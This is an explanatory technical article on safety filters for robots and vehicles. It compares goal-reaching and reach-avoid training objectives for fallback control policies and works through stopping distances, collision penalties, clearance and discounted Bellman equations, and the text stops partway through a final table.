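# Reach-avoid and goal-reaching training objectives for control policies used as safety filters

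## Safety filters, fallback policies and the states they can protect

A safety filter is a program that runs alongside the controller of a robot, car or aircraft. It checks every action the controller proposes and replaces or corrects any that would leave the system unable to avoid a failure. Engineers add filters so that they can use controllers they do not fully trust, especially neural networks. The filter's task is narrower than the controller's because it only has to keep the system able to avoid failure, regardless of destination, schedule or passenger comfort.

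The fallback policy (papers also say backup or recovery policy) is a second controller that brings the system to safety. A learning program can find one by trial and error in a simulator, provided someone defines what counts as doing well. One objective rewards the policy for reaching a safe place, usually with more reward for getting there sooner. Another counts a run as a success only if the policy reaches a safe place without a failure on the way. Explaining how these similar objectives differ takes some ideas from control theory, and the example of a car in front of a wall can introduce most of them.

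### A car in front of a wall

The car drives straight at the wall, and its state is described by its distance d to the wall and its speed v towards it. The brakes can decelerate the car at a rate of at most a, so it needs at least v²/(2a) to stop from speed v. With a = 5 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 40 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall at that speed has not hit anything yet, but no driver or software can prevent the collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

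*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses this example to distinguish states in which the car has hit the wall, states in which a collision has become unavoidable, and states from which full braking can still prevent one. The boundary of the last group is the curve d = v²/(2a). *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) adds that a car moving away from the wall is safe at any distance. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives a similar example of a drone that is unsafe before it hits anything because it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

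So a filter that checks only for contact acts too late. A filter that brakes at a fixed distance also works badly. Forty metres is just enough for a car travelling at 20 m/s and too little at 25 m/s, but far more than it needs at 5 m/s, when it can stop in 2.5 metres.

### States, margins and sets

The pair (d, v) is the car's state, which is enough information to predict what happens next for any action. An action, or control input, is what the controller sets at each moment, here an acceleration between full braking and full throttle. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The failure set contains the states the system must never enter, here those in which the car is in or past the wall. The target set contains the states a policy has to reach.

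Each set has a signed margin. The failure margin g is positive inside the failure set. For the car, g = −d, so the clearance, −g, is the distance to the wall. The target margin l is negative inside the target set. If the target is a marked bay between 10 and 20 metres from the wall, then l = |d − 15| − 5. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses these signs, under which a value of zero or below always means success. Many other papers use the opposite sign, so that positive values mean safety.

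A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some admissible control can keep the system in the set for ever. The car's collision-free states do not form such a set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explains that a car at the edge of the forbidden zone and still moving towards it will enter it, because limited brakes cannot stop the car instantly. The states in which the car is at rest short of the wall do form a control-invariant set. A control-invariant set that contains no failure states is called a safe set. It is usually easy to find a safe set but hard to find a large one. For example, Hsu and colleagues note in the review that a robot that never moves stays collision-free, though it may be of little use to its buyers. The largest safe set, called the maximal safe set or viability kernel, contains all states from which some control avoids failure for ever.

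Two more sets depend on the target. The table gives all three sets for the car and its bay, assuming the car can also reverse.

| Set | A state belongs to it if some control ... | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal safe set | keeps g ≤ 0 at all future times | d ≥ v²/(2a) when approaching, d ≥ 0 otherwise |
| Reach set | brings l to 0 or below at some time | every state |
| Reach-avoid set | brings l to 0 or below at some time, with g ≤ 0 up to then | every state at least 10 m from the wall; nearer than that, only states from which the car can stop in time |

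The reach-avoid set cannot, in general, be found by computing the maximal safe set and the reach set separately and taking their overlap. One of the two reasons given in the 2021 paper by Hsu and colleagues is that the control that keeps the system safe may be incompatible with the control that reaches the target. Suppose the bay were behind the wall. A parked car could stay safe by not moving, and it could reach the bay by driving through the wall, since the definition of the reach set puts no condition on failure. It could not reach the bay safely, so its state would be in the overlap but not in the reach-avoid set.

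The other reason is that the reach-avoid set can include states outside the maximal safe set. The car that cannot stop in time, 30 metres out at 20 m/s, is in the reach-avoid set because it rolls through the bay before hitting the wall. In the more extreme running example from the same paper, a point drifts upward at constant speed, can steer only sideways, and has to enter a target box without touching three obstacles or leaving a rectangular frame. The drift eventually carries it out of the frame from any state, so the maximal safe set is empty, but the reach-avoid set is not. Including such states is useful when the requirement is about the order of events. For example, an autonomous vehicle should not enter an intersection before it has reached a spot where cross traffic can see it.

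A safety filter needs a target where the system can remain safe after arriving. A suitable target is a base set, which is a small control-invariant set, clear of failure, with a known controller that keeps the system inside. For example, it could be the set of states in which a vehicle is stopped short of a wall. Any state that can reach a base set without failure can then stay safe forever by switching to the known controller on arrival, so the whole reach-avoid set lies inside the maximal safe set. Some systems cannot stop. In a race-track example from *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the car must keep moving at 0.1 m/s or more, and the base set consists of positions on the track at nearly that speed with the car pointing along the edge or away from it.

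### The three parts of a filter

A filter consists of a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. This division comes from the review by Hsu and colleagues, and recent work such as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) still uses it. The monitor takes the current state and the proposed action. It may pass the action only if the system has not already failed and the fallback policy could keep it safe from every state the action might lead to. It need not pass every action that meets this condition, so it may reject harmless ones. The intervention rule determines what happens when an action is rejected. The simplest rule switches control to the fallback policy. Others solve a small optimisation problem at every step and apply the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which avoids the jerky back-and-forth that switching can produce when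 the main controller keeps pushing the system towards the limit.

The safety guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the fallback policy can keep the system safe starting from the initial state. The filter allows an action only if the fallback can still keep the system safe afterwards. If the next proposed action fails this check, the filter can switch to the fallback, because the previous check established that it works from the current state. The argument holds for any main controller, even a badly trained or hostile one, and the fallback may never need to run.

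The argument also doesn't require a good fallback policy. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that its own version of the theorem holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will succeed, but that an ineffective one makes the filter intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. If the car's fallback policy brakes at half strength, the car needs a distance of v²/a to stop, so at 20 m/s the filter must take over 80 metres from the wall instead of 40. The car is just as safe as before, but at that speed it can no longer use the states between 40 and 80 metres from the wall.

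*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set of a fallback policy over a horizon of T seconds as the states from which that policy avoids failure for T seconds and ends inside the base set. At T = 0 the recoverable set is just the base set, and it grows with a longer horizon. In one of the paper's examples, a point mass moves in the plane past a forbidden disk, and its fallback policy always steers toward a line below the disk. A state from which this manoeuvre hits the disk is outside the recoverable set, even if swerving the other way would have avoided the disk. The recoverable set can never be larger than the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which at least one control strategy avoids failure.

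Training therefore affects the filter by determining which states the fallback policy can recover from (the recoverable set). If the policy fails from a state it could have been trained to recover from, the main controller cannot safely enter that state, however good the monitor is.

### The exact answer, and why it stops at about five variables

For small systems, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives both the best fallback policy and the maximal safe set. The method comes from pursuit games, which Rufus Isaacs studied at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. He noticed that instead of asking whether the pursuer catches the evader, one can ask how close the pursuer gets if both play as well as they can. Safety can be measured by degree in the same way. The score of a trajectory is the largest value that g takes along it, and the value function V(s) is the lowest score that any control can achieve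 from state s. If V(s) is zero or below, the state is safe.

For the approaching car, V = v²/(2a) − d. At 20 m/s and 30 metres, V is +10 because the car would overshoot by ten metres even with perfect braking. At 50 metres, V is −10 because the car can stop ten metres short.

Most systems have no such formula, and the computation goes through a recursion instead:

V(s) = max{ g(s), min over actions u of V(s₊) },

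where s₊ is the state one time step after action u. The worst moment from here on is either now or later, and the controller can influence only what comes later. If wind or another agent interferes, a maximum over the disturbances goes inside the minimum. A solver lays a grid over all states, starts from V = g and repeats the update until the numbers settle. The best fallback policy then picks, in each state, the action that leads to the lowest value. (The version that includes a target has a similar recursion with l in it.)

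The difficulty is that the grid's size multiplies with each new state variable. Wang and colleagues solve their race-track car, which has five variables, on a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 points would bring that to about 8 billion, or 32 gigabytes for one copy of V at four bytes per value. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 overview, called direct application intractable in most cases for this reason. The 2021 paper by Hsu and colleagues puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and Wang and colleagues put it at six on standard hardware today.

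Faster chips have sped up these calculations without much increasing the number of state variables they can handle. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) describe a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 points per variable in 16 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the answer while the robot moves. With 51 points per variable it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the time available per step in a controller running at 30 steps a second. They write that they "only move the constants". By comparison, Kim and colleagues' model of a highway car with realistic tyre forces has eight state variables.

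### As much reinforcement learning as the subject needs

Reinforcement learning does not use a grid. A learning program runs the system in a simulator, tries actions, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It looks for the policy with the largest sum of rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the sum.

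The value function in this setting is the best discounted sum available from each state, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over u of [ r(s, u) + γ V(s₊) ].

The learner starts with a guess for V and, after each observed step, moves it slightly towards the right-hand side. When γ is below 1, each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge if the program can store a separate number for every state. For large systems, a neural network called the critic represents the guess instead, and a second network, the actor, often represents the policy.

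The equation resembles the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion, except that it adds values over time instead of taking their maximum. This difference is important because good moments can offset a collision in a sum, but nothing that happens after a collision can lower the maximum of g.

The critic's output is an estimate. Hsu and colleagues warn in their review that a filter that uses a neural critic as its monitor has no guarantees, even if it works well in practice. A learned fallback policy therefore needs separate evidence before anyone can call the states it protects certified, and researchers use "certified" for three different kinds of evidence.

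### What "certified" can mean

The strongest claim is a proof that covers every state in a region. Nobody can check infinitely many trajectories, so the proof usually uses a function and shows that the set where it is zero or negative is control-invariant and contains no failure states. By Nagumo's theorem, proving that a closed set is invariant only requires showing that each border point has some action that does not push the state out. The car meets this condition because full braking on the curve d = v²/(2a) reduces the distance and the stopping distance at the same rate, so the state moves along the curve until the car stops at the wall. A Hamilton-Jacobi grid supports the same kind of claim, up to numerical error. Weekly and Bayen found that switching from double to single precision changed the classification of up to 0.1% of cells in their four-variable cases, and they advise treating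 a thin band along the border as uncertain.

A claim about a single state is much easier to verify. The filter takes the present state and the proposed action, simulates the fallback policy from there, and checks whether the simulated run, or rollout, reaches the base set without failure. Kim and colleagues stress that such a certificate applies only to the trajectory checked and does not establish that the policy can recover from anywhere else. This suits a filter well, because it only has to decide about the current state. However, the simulation must match reality. Otherwise, one trajectory is not enough, and the check must cover every state the disturbances could produce.

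The remaining kind of guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never enters the failure set. Failures can then happen even when every modelling assumption holds. Some of these guarantees bound the chance of failure over the whole run, and others bound it at each step. If each step had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, only about 37% of runs would get through a thousand steps without one. The randomness may come from the wind during a run, or from the draw of environments on which someone tested the policy. In the second case, the guarantee carries over only if deployment draws from the same distribution. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car on the road, where the dangerous events are often too rare to show up in the statistics.

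## What a goal-reaching objective rewards, and how it loses clearance

A goal-reaching objective rewards the fallback policy for arriving at its target, usually more for arriving early. Its plain forms don't account for failure, so engineers normally subtract a penalty for collisions. A large enough penalty keeps the policy from driving through obstacles, but the policy may still pass within a few centimetres of them because a near miss carries no penalty.

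### The common forms

Suppose a path first enters the target set after N steps. A minimum-time objective gives −1 for every step up to arrival, so the path scores −N. A sparse reward gives 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, so with discount factor γ the path scores γᴺ. Both scores depend only on N and fall as N grows, so among paths that are certain to arrive, both objectives rank those with fewer steps higher.

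A dense reward scores every step, most simply by how much closer that step brought the system to the target. If steps away from the target are penalized at the same rate as steps towards it are rewarded, every route to the target has the same undiscounted total, equal to the starting distance. Discounting gives early steps more weight, so a detour that begins by moving away from the target is penalized when the weight is greatest.

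So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, describe sparse and dense rewards as the usual ways to encourage goal-reaching, and warn that a badly specified dense reward can create unwanted local optima. For instance, a reward for getting closer to the target can trap a robot inside a U-shaped wall, because the robot has to move away from the target to get around the wall. A worse problem arises if the reward doesn't penalize steps away from the target. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, illustrate it with an agent that moves in circles, repeatedly collecting the progress reward without reaching the target.

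The collision penalty ρ is an extra charge for each step inside the failure set.

| Objective | Reward per step | Score of an N-step path | Payment for clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | −1 until arrival | −N | None |
| Sparse reward | 1 on arrival, otherwise 0 | γᴺ | None |
| Progress reward | Distance gained on the target | Distance at the start, if undiscounted | None |
| Any of these with a collision penalty | As above, minus ρ wherever g > 0 | As above, minus ρ for each failure step, discounted | None as long as g ≤ 0 |

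Real objectives often mix these forms. In one grid-world task, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives +1 at the goal and −0.1 per step. In a simulated robot-navigation task, it rewards both arrival and progress, and a collision ends the run with −1.

### A short cut through an obstacle

Take a discount of 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal. One path takes 10 steps and spends a single step, step 5, inside an obstacle. A detour around the obstacle takes 30 steps. If the run continues after the collision, the scores are:

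- short cut: 0.95¹⁰ − 0.95⁵ρ = 0.599 − 0.774ρ
- detour: 0.95³⁰ = 0.215

The shortcut scores higher whenever ρ is below about 0.50. With ρ = 0.3, a perfect learner would drive through the obstacle, and more training would only make it do so more reliably.

The break-even penalty depends on the map and the discount. It rises to 0.71 if the detour takes 60 steps. With a discount of 0.999, the penalty falls to 0.02 because twenty extra steps barely reduce the discounted return, though the learner's estimates also converge more slowly.

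For this objective, a collision penalty ρ of 1 or more works on every map, at least when actions have predictable results. A collision at step k can't come later than the arrival at step N, so a path that collides scores at most γᵏ(1 − ρ). When ρ is at least 1, this bound is zero or less, while every safe arrival scores above zero. This agrees with what Hsu and colleagues found at a discount of 0.95, where a penalty of 1 gave a decent reach-avoid set and 0.1 did not.

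### Why the penalty is hard to set

No such rule exists once each step has a negative reward. Under the undiscounted minimum-time objective, the detour scores −30 and the short cut scores −10 − ρ, so the detour scores higher only if the penalty ρ exceeds 20. A longer detour would need a larger penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues show the problem in a world with four states. Every step costs 1, the unsafe state is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away. Reaching either one ends the run. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than any other step, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the run soonest. Going to the goal is better only when entering the unsafe state costs more than 2.

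They also derive the break-even value in general, for undiscounted tasks in which every run has to end somewhere. The reward for entering an unsafe state must be below

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C },

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards per step. D is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that do end. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and it is 1 when actions have fully predictable results. In the four-state world D is 2 and C is 1, which gives −2. Below this value every optimal policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. Above it, they prove, optimal policies do not.

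Computing D and C requires knowing what every such policy does from every state, which nobody knows for a real robot. The algorithm therefore estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values observed so far in training.

One could instead choose a very large penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that any large enough penalty gives controllers that are both safe and optimal, but in practice large penalties make learning harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in their grid world, and learning took longer with the larger ones. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a weaving path that in places left its permitted lane. With a low penalty, only 1.8% of test runs stayed within the limits. A high penalty kept all of them within the limits but raised the typical sideways tracking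 error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres, about twice the error a safe controller could achieve.

When collisions happen by chance, the size of the penalty determines how much collision risk a path can carry and still score higher than a safer one. Suppose the short cut now runs beside the obstacle and hits it at step 5 with probability q, and that a collision ends the run. Its average score is 0.599(1 − q) − 0.774ρq, where ρ is the penalty, against 0.215 for the detour. With no penalty, the short cut scores higher at any collision risk below 64%. A penalty of 1 lowers that limit to 28%, a penalty of 10 to 4.6%, and a penalty of 100 to 0.5%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

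Knox and colleagues did this kind of calculation for nine published driving reward functions. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. They then calculated the crash rate below which driving scores better than staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so the standard is unfair to it.) Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error to adjust them.

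Those rewards were meant for driving to a destination, but a fallback policy trained on the same kind of sum has the same difficulty.

### Two paths that never collide

Raising the collision penalty can't change the ranking of two collision-free paths, because the penalty doesn't affect either score. Suppose one path reaches the goal in 10 steps and passes an obstacle with 0.05 m of clearance, while another takes 14 steps and keeps 0.40 m away. With a discount factor of 0.95, they score 0.599 and 0.488, so the objective favors the path with less clearance, however large the penalty is.

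Then a gust of wind pushes the robot 0.1 m towards the obstacle. The robot collides on the tight path but still has 0.30 m of clearance on the wide path.

Raising the discount factor doesn't make the wide path score higher either. At 0.999 it still scores lower, 0.986 against 0.990, and with no discounting the two paths score the same.

Ignoring failure and ignoring clearance are separate faults, and a collision penalty addresses only the first. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about driving rewards: collision penalties treat a near-collision exactly like a safer drive. In the example above, the near-collision earns a higher reward than the safer one because it is quicker.

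Some driving rewards do penalize closeness. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses an exponential penalty that is high around an obstacle and nearly vanishes farther away. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) has one term for collisions and another that depends on the time gap to the vehicles ahead and behind. In the two-path example, a small penalty would be enough to make the wide path score higher. If the tight path spends steps 4, 5 and 6 within 0.2 m of the obstacle, a penalty of 0.05 for each of those steps lowers its score to 0.483, just below the wide path's.

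But the penalty is one more weight to tune, and it can also be too high. Suppose the only way to the target is through a long gap that keeps the robot within 0.2 m of a wall for nine of its ten steps. At 0.1 per step, the discounted penalties total 0.70. Arriving is worth only 0.599, so the robot scores better by staying where it is. Knox and colleagues criticise this type of reward more generally. They consider a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles a heuristic about how to drive, and argue that a reward should measure outcomes.

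Random disturbances in the simulator can indirectly restore clearance. If collisions end the run with a penalty of 1, the wide path scores higher once more than about 8% of training runs on the tight path collide at step 5. With a penalty of 10, the threshold drops to about 1.3%. This works only for disturbances that are simulated, and only if they cause collisions often enough to affect training.

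### What the filter loses

A filter that simulates its fallback policy does not search for a better one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the simulated policy in model predictive shielding as fixed. In the first example, the filter keeps the robot out of the state where the short cut begins, because the fallback policy would go through the obstacle from there, even though a safe 30-step detour exists. The filter also excludes every earlier state from which the fallback policy would lead into that one, so the excluded region can extend far back from the obstacle. If the robot starts inside this region, the filter has no safe fallback.

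The tight path causes a less obvious loss. Its clearance of 0.05 m passes the check if the simulation is exact. But a certificate that allows for 0.1 m of position error requires g ≤ −0.1 along the whole simulated run, so it rejects the path, even though the robot might well have got through. If the fallback policy had learned the wide path instead, the same starting state would have stayed in the protected set.

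Using the critic's value in place of a simulation is riskier. Under the sparse reward, a value of 0.215 can come from a guaranteed arrival after 30 steps or a 36% chance of arriving after 10. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect of discounting in its value function, where a distant target lowers the value even if success is likely. With a penalty of 0.3, the path through the obstacle has a higher value (0.367) than the safe detour, so no threshold on the value could accept the detour and reject the collision.

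### What the objective does well, and what can repair it

A goal-reaching objective needs only a test for arrival and perhaps a clock, and it works with standard learning algorithms. It suits the main controller, whose job is to reach a goal while the filter keeps the system safe. Speed can also be useful in a fallback policy, because the filter simulates only a limited time ahead and a run that arrives after that doesn't count. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that has to return to its dock before the battery runs out.

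Reaching the target quickly conflicts with keeping clearance when several routes lead to the target and the quickest one passes close to an obstacle. In other cases the two goals agree. For the car in front of the wall, full braking stops the car soonest and also leaves the most room.

The easiest way to fix an objective that ignores collisions is to end the run when one happens. A robot that takes the short cut then never gets the reward at the goal, so the detour scores higher even with no collision penalty. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, this change helped, but the learned policies still hit obstacles in part of the space. Ending the run backfires if every step lowers the score, because a robot that collides avoids the deductions for the remaining steps. In the minimum-time version of the example, the short cut scores −5 − ρ, so the penalty ρ must exceed 25 instead of 20.

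A penalty repairs the same part, and a formula can take over some of the tuning. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its filter policy with +1 for each safe step and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving the safe set, which also ends the run. At a discount of 0.95 that penalty is 20, as much as an endless series of safe steps is worth. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes failure permanent, with a charge of C at every step from then on. If a failure follows at most H steps after the action that made it unavoidable, safe actions are sure to score higher when

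C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.95, C must exceed 0.29 when H is 5 and 6.8 when H is 40. A system that can be doomed long before it hits anything therefore needs a much larger charge.

Too harsh a collision penalty can also teach a policy not to move at all if it still collides often early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

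Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a threshold. The learner maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost, for example the average number of collisions per run, below that threshold. The designer no longer has to say how many steps a collision is worth. However, Yun and colleagues point out that these methods don't guarantee that the learned policy stays below the threshold. Even if it does, the threshold applies to an average, so a threshold of 0.01 collisions per run allows a policy that always collides from one starting state in a hundred, and a filter would lose all of those states. The threshold can also be hard to choose. For running costs such as energy, So and colleagues explain that too small a threshold makes the problem unsolvable and too large a one has no effect. Clearance matters to the learner only if the designer includes closeness in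 the cost.

*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that a suitable sum of rewards can equal the probability of reaching the target without failing first. In a simple case, a run earns a reward of 1 on arrival, ends at any failure and has no discount, so the average score is the fraction of runs that arrive safely. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) calls discounted sums ill-suited to the purpose because one violation spoils a whole trajectory, but this undiscounted sum accounts fully for failure. It still gives the tight path and the wide path the same score if neither ever collides in the simulator.

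## How a reach-avoid objective works

The objective that Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2021 distinguishes the tight path from the wide one because it uses the margins to score each path. One margin is how deep the path gets into the target set, the other is how close it comes to failure on the way, and the score is the worse of the two.

### One score from two margins

Take a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and suppose for the moment that the run stops at step t. Its score is

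max{ l(sₜ), max over k ≤ t of g(sₖ) }.

The first number is zero or below if the system is in the target set at step t. The second is the worst failure margin so far, and it is zero or below if the system has stayed out of the failure set until then. The score at step t is the larger of the two, so it is zero or below only if both conditions hold. The payoff of a path is its lowest score over all stopping times t, and the value V(s) is the lowest payoff that any control can achieve from s. The reach-avoid set is the set of states where V(s) is zero or below.

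The next table follows a robot that cuts through an obstacle at step 2 and reaches its target at step 4.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin l | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Failure margin g | −1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Worst g so far | −1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Score if the run stops here | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +0.2 |

The worst g so far never decreases. Once it reaches +0.2, every later score is at least +0.2, even if the robot drives to the middle of the target and stays there. The scores before the collision are also positive because the robot had not yet reached the target. The payoff is therefore +0.2, and the path counts as a failure. A detour that keeps g at −0.4 or below and ends equally deep in the target scores −0.4 or lower, however many steps it takes.

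A reach-avoid objective has no collision penalty to choose, because only the signs of l and g determine which states belong to the set. Multiplying g by ten changes many payoffs but leaves the set unchanged.

A failure after arrival does not affect the payoff, because the minimum over time can be taken at the moment of arrival. A fallback policy trained this way therefore still needs a base set as its target.

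### How much clearance is worth

Suppose four paths reach the deepest point of the target, where l = −0.5, but differ in how close they come to an obstacle on the way.

| Smallest clearance on the path | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The wide path, with 0.40 m of clearance, now scores better than the tight one, with 0.05 m. A sparse reward ranked the tight path higher because it took 10 steps and the wide one took 14. The payoff does not depend on the number of steps, so the wide path would still score better if it took 1,400.

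Beyond 0.50 m, extra clearance earns nothing, because the depth of the target is then the worse of the two numbers. This limit has nothing to do with how much clearance the robot needs. A narrow charging dock might have a depth of only 0.02, in which case all four paths score −0.02 and the policy has no reason to prefer any of them. The designer can raise the limit by rescaling l. Doubling it leaves the target set as it was but gives the original target a depth of 1, and the four payoffs become −0.05, −0.40, −0.60 and −0.90. (Larger values of l have a cost of their own once discounting comes in.)

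The payoff also depends only on the worst moment on a path. If the robot starts 0.05 m from a wall, every path from there scores −0.05 at best, whether it later passes an obstacle at 0.06 m or at 0.40 m.

### The Bellman equation and its false solutions

To learn V, a program needs a recursion from one state to the next. At state s there are two options. Stopping now scores max{l(s), g(s)}. Continuing to the next state s₊ scores max{g(s), V(s₊)}, because g(s) counts towards the worst margin at every later stopping time, and everything else belongs to the path from s₊. The value is the better of the two:

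V(s) = min{ max{l(s), g(s)}, max{g(s), min over u of V(s₊)} }.

Since g(s) appears in both halves, the equation simplifies to

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V(s₊) } }.

Without l(s), this would be the recursion for the maximal safe set. The l(s) term adds the option of counting the run as finished. Hsu and colleagues also use a version with an opponent, for a game in which one car tries to reach a target while a second car tries to catch the first.

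The true value function satisfies this equation, but other functions can too. For example, a robot stuck in a safe place outside its target, with l = 3 and g = −1, will never reach the target, so its true value is 3. The equation for this state is V = max{−1, min{3, V}}, which every number from −1 to 3 satisfies. A program that starts with an estimate of −1 will never change it, and will keep classifying the stuck robot as able to reach its target safely.

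Discounted sums of rewards avoid this because each Bellman update shrinks the difference between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. Such an update is called a contraction, and its equation has only one solution. But for the stuck robot, the guesses −1 and 0 stay exactly 1 apart after every update. Even when the robot isn't stuck, a guess that is too low can persist through the updates in any safe state where the robot can wait, because waiting appears to lead to a good state.

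A grid solver can avoid the problem by starting from V = max{l, g}, the score for stopping immediately. After k updates, V is the best payoff achievable within k steps, so it approaches the right answer from above. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) counts this dependence on the starting guess as a drawback of finite-horizon methods. The dependence is a more serious problem for a neural network, because its estimates can become too high or too low during training, and nothing in the equation corrects the ones that are too low.

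*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point at position x on a line moves to 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The point has to get below −1 while staying above −2. If the control pushes left and the disturbance pushes right, both as hard as they can, the next position is 1.01x − 0.005. A point that starts at 0.5 then stays there, one that starts further left reaches the target, and one that starts further right drifts away, so the reach-avoid set is the interval from −2 to 0.5. However, the undiscounted equation has another solution that gives a different set.

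A second difficulty in the same example is that the value function has a jump, and neural networks approximate smooth functions more easily than functions with jumps. Just to the left of 0.5 the true value is about −0.5, since the point eventually reaches the middle of the target, but at 0.5 it jumps to +1.5. Wang and colleagues note that the value function for the maximal safe set may also have jumps when the horizon is infinite, and mention a discount factor as one possible remedy.

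### Discounting as a chance of stopping early

Hsu and colleagues restore the contraction with a change that has a simple interpretation. At each step the run ends on the spot with probability 1 − γ and receives the score for stopping there. With probability γ it continues as before:

V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)} + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V_γ(s₊) } }.

At γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average.

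For the stuck robot and a discount of 0.9, the equation becomes V = 0.3 + 0.9V, and 3 is now the only solution. A program that starts from −1 gets −0.6, −0.24 and +0.08 in its first three updates, so it has the correct sign after the third. With a discount of 0.99, it needs 29 updates to reach the correct sign.

The update is a contraction. Changing one entry in a maximum or minimum changes the result by no more than the change in the entry, so if two guesses for V_γ differ by at most e in every state, the terms in curly brackets also differ by at most e. The factor γ in front reduces that difference to at most γe.

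Q-learning is a method that stores a value Q(s, u) for each combination of state and action, namely the value of taking action u now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed step it moves the stored number a fraction α of the way towards the right-hand side of the equation:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α [ (1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)} + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u′ of Q(s₊, u′) } } − Q(s, u) ].

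In the paper, this rule has a maximum over the next action u′. That must be a mistake, because the equation for V_γ requires a minimum. Low values are good here, so using the maximum would calculate values as if the policy took its worst action at every later step.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the rule converges to the right values with probability 1 for a finite table of states and actions. The proof requires that the program keep trying every action in every state, and that α shrink so that its sum is infinite but the sum of its squares is finite.

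Their main theorem is about which states the discounted value function accepts. Every state with V_γ at or below zero belongs to the true reach-avoid set, and a larger discount factor never removes a state from the accepted set. Stopping at once is one of the options that V already chooses from, so max{l(s), g(s)} can't be lower than V(s). The discounted equation mixes some of this number into the value at every step, which can raise the result but not lower it. As γ approaches 1, V_γ approaches V, and the accepted set grows towards the true one. (For the last part, the true set needs an interior, and V must not be flat at zero along the border.)

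For a filter this is the safer kind of error, since wrongly rejecting a state only costs the main controller some room.

### Four states in a row

A chain of four states shows how a good state can be rejected. The system moves one state to the right at each step and stays in the fourth, which is the target. It never fails, though in the third state it comes within 0.5 of the failure set.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
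|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin l | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Failure margin g | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Undiscounted value | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Discount 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −1 |
| Discount 0.99 | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −1 |

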